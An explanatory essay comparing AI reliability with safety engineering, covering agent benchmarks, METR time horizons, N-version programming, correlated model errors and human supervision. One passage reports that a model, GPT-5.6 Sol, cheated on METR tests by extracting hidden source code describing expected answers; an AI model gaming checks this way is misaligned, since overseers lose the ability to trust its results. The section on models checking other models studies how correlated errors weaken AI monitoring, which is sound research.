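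Programmers also use imperfect cues, such as the low-pressure alarm meant to show a loss of firefighting water. But any reviewer could question that choice because it was in the design, whereas developers have to run experiments to discover which cues a trained component uses.

Trained components can also be sensitive to very small changes. A modest colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Imagine a component that multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results to get a score for "person". Changing every number by 0.004, roughly one step of brightness on an ordinary screen, can shift the score by

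$$150{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.004 = 0.6$$

if every change pushes the same way. That could easily turn "person" into "no person", although the two images would look identical to a human. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.0015. Real components are much more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one for tiny changes. Ordinary noise is therefore much less dangerous than a change that somebody has chosen to cause an error.

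With language models, small changes in wording or layout can matter. Kelly and colleagues wrote four versions of each question, changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the arrangement of an image while keeping the logic the same. A model's failure on one version only weakly predicted failure on the others. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers out of 324. (This also suggests that one model may be a poor check on another.)

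A shutdown program can also be sensitive to small changes in its input, since it does nothing at 11.99 bar and closes the valve at 12.01. But engineers chose that threshold and can test on both sides of it.

### Different answers to the same request

Conventional software usually repeats its errors exactly. An automatic shutdown wrongly set to trip at 15 bar will fail to trip at 13 bar every time, so an engineer can reproduce the failure and trace its cause. The main exceptions are faults that depend on timing or on a rare internal state.

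A language model may answer the same request differently each time. It writes text in short pieces, calculating a probability for every possible next piece and then choosing one at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely pieces. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most likely piece, so its output for a given request should be the same each time.

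In practice the model's output still varies, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the result to 1000, and adding another 0.4 again gives 1000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8, which it rounds to 1001. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of such sums can depend on how many other requests the server is handling and how its chips divide the work. The difference rarely matters, but when two pieces of text are almost equally probable, it can determine which one the model chooses. Everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has many chances to be affected.

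Rounding also affects conventional programs that split a calculation across several processors. Flight-control designers avoid the problem by fixing how and when the software runs. Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically.

### Wrong answers with no error signal

A conventional program that tries to divide by zero or open a missing file will often stop with an error message. People can see this failure, and in a fail-safe design it may be harmless. A trained component generally produces an output for any input in the right format, even if the input is nonsense. Kelly and colleagues collected 5,823 failed answers from 18 models, and 95% were simply wrong. The other 5% were easy for a user or another program to notice, such as refusals and answers cut off by a length limit.

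Mature systems also have silent errors. The stuck gauge at Buncefield kept showing a plausible level while the tank overflowed. But a gauge produces one number, which a second gauge can check, and a language model's output is harder to check because it is fluent text on almost any subject. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was not the airline's policy. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI.

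Silent errors would matter less if a model's stated confidence showed when to distrust it. This requires both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 80% of its jobs right and reports 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the jobs it got wrong.

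Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, improved on customer service tasks but stagnated or got worse on research tasks. Even on customer service tasks, most models' ratings were little better than chance at identifying failures, and severe overconfidence remained common.

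Hedging in the text is also hard to use as a warning. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases examined, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. But the researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so hedged answers may not be more likely to be wrong.

### Two years of AI agents

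Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to see whether agents were becoming more reliable as they became more accurate. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

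Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also paraphrased each task five ways, altered the names and data formats of the agents' tools, and injected faults, such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 20%. They scored consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the agents' confidence predicted success, then averaged the three into an overall reliability score. They scored rule-breaking separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

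Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong. Apart from calibration, rule-following improved most clearly. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

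In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA when the researchers reworded the task. This is odd because a person would probably find broken tools harder to handle than a reworded task.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order, and their costs varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their behavior varies more between runs.

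Their formula for outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail. If a share $p$ of a task's runs succeed, the task counts as

$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is the average of this number over all its tasks. A task counts as 1 if its runs always succeed or always fail, and as 0 if half of them succeed.

Two agents can both be right 90% of the time but differ in consistency. One always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so each task scores 1 and the agent's overall consistency is 1. The other has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is $(2\times0.9-1)^2=0.64$.

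| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Chance that all five runs of a task succeed | 90% | 59% |
| Chance that at least one of two runs succeeds | 90% | 99% |

(The 0.64 assumes that the true success rate is known. If researchers estimate it from five runs, as in this study, the average score comes out at about 0.71, so the measure slightly flatters variable agents.)

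The steady agent is easier to manage, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to somebody else. But the formula gives the same score to a task the agent always fails as to one it always completes. If a new model succeeds half the time on a task its predecessor never completed, the consistency score for that task drops from 1 to 0, even though few people would call the new model less useful. Some of the lag in consistency may therefore come from newer agents sometimes succeeding where older ones always failed. Rabanser and colleagues found a hint of this on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeed doesn't have this problem, since it can't fall if the success rate on every task rises.

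The researchers admit several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) on each. Their choice of measures was partly subjective, and they used a language model to judge rule-breaking. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use. That setting wasn't available for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so part of those models' variation was ordinary random sampling. The study is already somewhat dated, since its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have several successors.

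### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after late July 2026. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four versions each, and more than half of the questions include an image. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would get a whole family right in 16 tries, four for each version.

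The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they got all 16 tries right for 86% of families, with a range from 80.5% (Gemini 4 Carbon) to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Small differences between models became large when all 16 tries had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

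Scores inevitably drop when a test requires 16 correct answers instead of one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its 97.8% on a single try would have become $0.978^{16}$, or 70%. It scored 92.4% because it got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time, which is much closer to how conventional software fails. The weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was far more erratic. In four tries at the same question, it had an 84% chance of being right at least once but only a 53% chance of being right every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from variation between tries.

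These percentages are not failure rates for everyday questions. The test is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of their screening models had failed it. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, which makes people look better. Even so, individual people working without tools got only 90.8% of the answers right. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right, so the test can't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

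The test does show that people and models make different mistakes. Before the hardest questions were removed, people did best on questions about images and worst on arithmetic and following procedures, while models did the reverse. Misperceived images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly because the models miscounted or got positions and directions wrong. This matters for any machine that has to interpret images, but the test used general-purpose language models, so its results may not carry over to specialised systems such as Waymo's.

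### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on tasks whose answers can be checked. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

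An agent with a 27-hour horizon is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. This does not mean that it can work unattended for 27 hours. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times people on tasks, most of them in software, gives each agent six runs at each task, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

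An agent that succeeds half the time could be either steady or variable, and in practice it is a mixture. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Even an 80% success rate would fall short of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99% because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

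Extending METR's curve beyond the measured points gives a rough estimate. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length, and when fitted to GPT-5's two points, it reaches 99% at about 30 seconds. But this estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape. In March, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would as much as double the 80% horizons of recent models. If GPT-5's 80% horizon were 50 minutes instead of 25, the same calculation would put its 99% horizon at about five minutes, ten times as long. The 99% horizon is therefore effectively unknown, though METR expects it to grow at a similar pace to the others.

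The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

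### Does capability bring reliability?

There is a good argument that agents that can complete longer tasks must also be more reliable, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. Suppose that task length is measured by how long a human would take, and that each minute of work carries the same small chance of an error that ruins the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks then makes such an error about once every 87 minutes of work. To complete half of all 27-hour tasks, it can make one only about once every 2,300 minutes.

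The GPT-5 results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If random slips were the only cause of failure, nearly every two-hour task would have had both successes and failures, because six runs with a 50% chance of success have only a one in 32 chance of all succeeding or all failing. But about two-thirds of the tasks gave the same result every time. Much of the growth in horizons may therefore come from agents learning to do kinds of task they previously couldn't do at all, which need not make them less likely to slip on other tasks.

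Agents can also check their work and try again. With a perfect check, the variable agent's success rate rises from 90% to 99% after two tries and 99.9% after three. The steady agent gains nothing from trying again, but the check at least reveals errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Most checks aren't perfect. If the variable agent is wrong 10% of the time, and a check catches 80% of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one, two wrong answers pass for every 90 right ones. About 2% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, however many times the agent tries. Only a better check or fewer initial errors will lower that share.

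Good checks are easier to find in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can run tests or verify each step of a proof. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

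An agent may also pass a check without doing the work. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how such attempts were treated. A test that works well for conventional software may therefore be a poor safeguard against an agent that looks for ways around it.

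*Humanity's First Exam* gives the argument mixed support. The models that were most accurate on a single try generally did best when all 16 answers had to be right, and GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between tries at the same question. Extra reasoning, which lets a model check its work, also helped greatly with some tasks. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and procedural families it got right on all 16 tries rose from 55% to 97.5%, but the share for vision families rose only from 67% to 70%. A model that misreads an image will probably misread it again, and more reasoning based on that misreading doesn't correct it.

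Rabanser and colleagues reply that a separate measure of reliability is redundant only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the steady and variable agents do. This is true, but reliability may still rise with capability, and Kelly and colleagues' results for newer models suggest that it often does on short questions.

The evidence from ordinary work is less encouraging. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the horizon for Google's.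 The gap partly reflects differences in the tasks and in how success was judged, and the METR-based estimates are extrapolations. But METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them against clear criteria, which isn't true of a lot of office work.

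## Redundancy and failures that strike every copy

Engineers often build a reliable system from unreliable parts by adding copies of them. This works well when the copies break at different times, as worn valves usually do, but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent copies at once.

### Two valves instead of one

The plant's shutdown valve sticks at a rate $\lambda$ of two per million hours, which with yearly tests means a chance of about 0.009 that it is stuck when the pressure rises. Suppose the plant adds an identical valve to the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves stick independently, the chance that both are stuck at a time $t$ after the last test is about $(\lambda t)^2$. The average over the interval $T$ between tests is

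$$\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 0.0001$$

so the second valve makes a failure more than 80 times less likely.

But some causes, such as dirt in the pipe or a technician who uses the wrong grease, would jam both valves. Engineers commonly allow for this by assuming that a fixed share of failures, called the beta factor, affects every copy. If the share is 5%, common causes contribute 5% of 0.009, or about 0.00044, and the total rises to roughly 0.0005. A third valve would cut the independent part from 0.0001 to about one in a million, but the common-cause part would stay at 0.00044.

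A design flaw, such as the wrong limit of 15 bar, is the extreme case, with a beta factor of 100%.

### Programs that vote

Identical copies of a program share every mistake, so researchers in the 1970s proposed having separate teams write their own versions from the same specification. In this method, called N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the system accepts the majority answer.

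Butler and Finelli calculate what this could achieve. Suppose three versions run once a second and each gets one run in a million wrong. On its own, each version fails about once every 278 hours. The voting system fails only when at least two versions fail on the same run. If they fail independently, the rate is about

$$3p^2 \times 3600 = 3\times(10^{-6})^2\times 3600 \approx 1.1\times 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

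or once in roughly 100 million hours. Three mediocre programs would add up to one with ultra-high reliability.

If the versions' failures are not independent, the system's chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. If all three versions shared just one in a hundred of their failures, the system would fail about once in 28,000 hours, more than 3,000 times as often as the calculation that assumes independence predicts. Much rarer overlaps would still make that calculation badly wrong, and no practical amount of testing would find them.

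Butler and Finelli accept the assumption that physical breakdowns are independent if the computers sit in separate boxes with their own power supplies and shielding. No similar separation exists for programmers, who read the same specification and may find the same parts of it hard.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

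Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which must be zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Two of the resulting programs failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The common faults did not come from the specification or from a shared teacher, since they all involved programs from both universities.

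The experiment drew fierce criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avižienis and his former students. Avižienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes N-version development as a disciplined process, with communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed no such process, that the program was too small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few.

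In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and that the students' programs had lower failure rates than the critics had published for their own experiments. The critics' best evidence was a later project in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. That count doesn't show how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

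The reply seems convincing on the main point, especially since a NASA-led group, Eckhardt and colleagues, reached the same conclusion in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They used 20 versions from four universities and a development method close to the one the critics recommended. The critics were right that the original program was small, at a few hundred lines, and the result may not carry over to large industrial software.

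### Hatton's defence of several versions

Les Hatton, a software engineer, argued in 1997 that several versions of a program can be worth having even if they don't fail independently. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, the average version failed on about 700 cases per million, and the average trio of voting versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one. Voting still cut failures by a factor of about 18, and Hatton doubted that spending the same money on a single good version would achieve as much.

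His argument assumes that better programs would gain at least as much from voting as worse ones. That is uncertain, because testing may first remove the mistakes peculiar to one program and leave the mistakes that everybody makes. Knight and Leveson suggest this as one explanation for their results. They also complained that hardly anybody had compared N-version programming with spending the same resources on better testing or mathematical proof.

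Some mature systems use two versions of a program without voting between them. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when the programs disagreed. Both systems can stop safely, so they don't need to determine which program is right. They can still fail if both programs make the same mistake.

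### Identical backups

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is the classic case of a backup failing in the same way as the original. The rocket had two units for measuring its position and movement, with identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer, and the other was ready to take over.

About 37 seconds after the engine ignition sequence began, both units tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed to a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and the number was too large. The software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal speed about five times more slowly, and its programmers had left this conversion unprotected. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as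 they would go, and the rocket broke up.

The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The official inquiry attributed the decision to shut down a unit after such an error to a culture that considered only random hardware failures. Switching to the other unit helps when a chip has broken, but not when the other unit runs the same software and receives the same number.

Digital controls at nuclear plants have had similar problems. In November 1994, engineers at Turkey Point in Florida discovered a flaw in the sequencers, the devices that switch on emergency equipment in the right order. If a real signal arrived during certain automatic self-tests, a sequencer could fail to respond. All four sequencers at the site's two reactors had the same flaw, which checks before installation had missed. At Forsmark in Sweden in July 2006, a voltage surge from outside the plant knocked out two of four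 battery-backed power supplies of the same design. The other two kept working, but nothing in the design guaranteed that they would. Neither event caused an accident. Such events are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that duplicated nuclear safety equipment can share a hidden weakness for years.

### Failures across thousands of organisations

A common cause can also disable unrelated computers that share a supplier. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its security program for Windows computers. The update called for 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed the whole computer.

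CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems at the same time, and a spare computer was useless if it had received the same update. Many machines crashed every time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The fault was in conventional software. Sending the update to a small share of customers first would have limited the damage.

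Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026) describes a more recent case, on 13 November 2026, in which a flood of connection attempts destabilised old equipment on the FAA's telecommunications network. The agency stopped departures across the United States, and every aircraft landed safely. Preliminary findings point to two sites, one of which had a newly installed router. Three days earlier, the FAA had extended a new AI traffic-management system nationwide, but officials ruled it out as a cause.

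### Programs written by AI agents

N-version programming never became common, partly because paying several teams is expensive. AI agents can now write dozens of versions cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the 1980s anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the same kind of 200-case filter, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further cases. But two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

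Most of the faulty programs failed at the same task, determining whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and with several agents. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

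In tests by Ron and colleagues, the average trio of programs that voted on results failed on 131 cases, against 387 for the average single program. They regard their voting results as strong evidence that the method is useful, but one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of that 387, and voting easily outweighs a single outlier. The share of faultless results rose only from 56% for single programs to 68% for trios. Voting also helped less than it had with programs written by people.

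| Experiment | Versions | Failures per million cases, one version | Failures per million cases, three voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | 18 times |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

This comparison is rough, because the three experiments used different test cases, and one specification can't represent all software.

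In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 72% did.

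Voting raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five. The gain was less than half of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only about a quarter when one model wrote all the programs. Mixing models helped most, mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models reached 0.97, but the best single model, GPT-OSS, scored 0.98 without voting.

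Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. In one problem about connections on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the grid's size and ignored where the values were. The study left out the largest frontier models, so its reliability scores are probably too low for current ones. The correlations may be harder to remove, since the problems were short and precisely specified, which should have given the models fewer chances to misread them in the same way.

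### When models agree on a wrong answer

Different language models also make the same mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84% of the questions right, while the best single model got 91%.

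Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more alike in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code. The first study compared which wrong answers models chose, while the second compared which tests programs failed. Mistakes in the leaderboards' answer keys may also help explain the difference. If the official answer is wrong, good models tend to agree on the right one, and the first study counts this as a shared error.

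Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, and a few may have had faulty answer keys. Still, if every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

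### One model as a check on another

This matters because companies increasingly use one model to check the work of another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both will accept a false claim:

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1%, so the checker catches 90% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, and the checker catches only 58%.

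In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Using 0.26 instead of 0.36 would lower the 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate would lower it to 2.9%, so in this example a more accurate checker helps more than one from another family. The actual measurements, which came from reading the models' internal activity, also showed little benefit from mixing families. Two models from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With a second way of reading the activity, the same-family pairs had the lower rate.

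More checkers help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx 2.2$$

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A judgment counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

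A second model is still useful as a filter, since it catches 58% of mistakes. But it is dangerous to treat agreement between two models as if their errors were independent.

### Fleets that run one model

Shared errors also make failures happen together, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Imagine 1,000 driverless cars that each have a one in 1,000 chance of getting stuck on any day. If they get stuck independently, the city has about one stuck car a day. If a shared error always stops them all together, the city has none for almost three years on average and then 1,000 at once. The average rate is the same in both cases, but 1,000 stuck cars at once are much harder to tow than one a day.

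On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers, and many traffic lights went dark. Numerous Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came too slowly. According to the company, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The driving software thus handled most of the junctions, but every car relied on the same confirmation service, which had enough capacity only when requests came at different times.

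Human drivers also get stuck, but they don't all depend on the same office for help. A single update can correct a whole fleet, as with the A320, but a faulty update can also make many machines fail at once, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

Kim and colleagues simulated a similar effect in hiring. In their model, 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those rejected may have been poor candidates, but when one model underrates an applicant, the others often do too.

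### Backups that work differently

Mature systems often protect against shared flaws with a simple backup that works on a different principle. The spring-loaded relief valve on the pressure tank contains no software, so a programming mistake can't disable it. Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, has a computer-based protection system and a second one built from magnetic logic. After the breakers stuck at Salem, US regulators required reactors like it to have separate equipment that starts emergency cooling water and stops the turbine if the normal shutdown fails. On the Airbus A320, two types of computer with different processors and software share the flight controls. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still move the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser mechanically.

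These backups can be simple because they do only part of the job. The A320's mechanical controls only have to keep the aircraft stable while the crew tries to restore the computers. But a backup that works on a different principle can still fail. The separate switch at Buncefield failed for an unrelated reason, and if engineers had set the relief valve using the same wrong figure they used for the computer, both would have acted too late.

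AI-enabled software can have backups of this kind too. A light beam in front of the cutting machine can stop the blade when anything breaks the beam, whether or not the camera recognises a person in a grey coat. The beam will cause more false alarms, but it doesn't share the camera's blind spots. A fixed rule that blocks any change to the interval between valve tests would protect the shutdown system, whatever led the maintenance agent to propose the change.

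Such backups work only when a simple device or rule can detect the danger. No device like a light beam can detect a wrong diagnosis or an outdated repair procedure, and often the only check available is another model or a person.

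## When people must supervise or take over

When no simple device can detect a dangerous mistake, designers often rely on a person to catch it. Pilots watch the autopilot, drivers watch the car, and programmers approve an agent's proposed actions. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly placed to do this job, in large part because of automation itself.

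### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks usually include watching the automation and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make a few well-timed adjustments and it settles smoothly. Inexperienced operators overshoot in both directions, and experts may do the same after years of only watching a screen. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automation of the time relied on skills that operators had gained by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would not have.

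Operators also need time to learn what the plant is doing. In manual plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once. The automation has probably handed over because something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is unlikely to have either.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, the operator can't check each decision as it happens,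 and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on control, simulator practice, and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The most successful automation rarely needs human help, so it may require the most spending on operator training.

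The paper is five pages long and has almost no data of its own, so it can't show how often handovers fail. It also doesn't show that less automation would be safer, and jet accident rates fell greatly as cockpits became more automated. The argument is better read as a prediction about which accidents will remain.

### Mode confusion, automation bias and loss of skill

Mode confusion occurs when people believe the automation is doing one thing while its settings make it do another. For example, the crew of an A320 near Strasbourg in 1992 probably meant to set a descent angle but set a descent speed instead. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends without checking it properly, even when evidence contradicts it. Loss of skill means people can no longer do the task well themselves.

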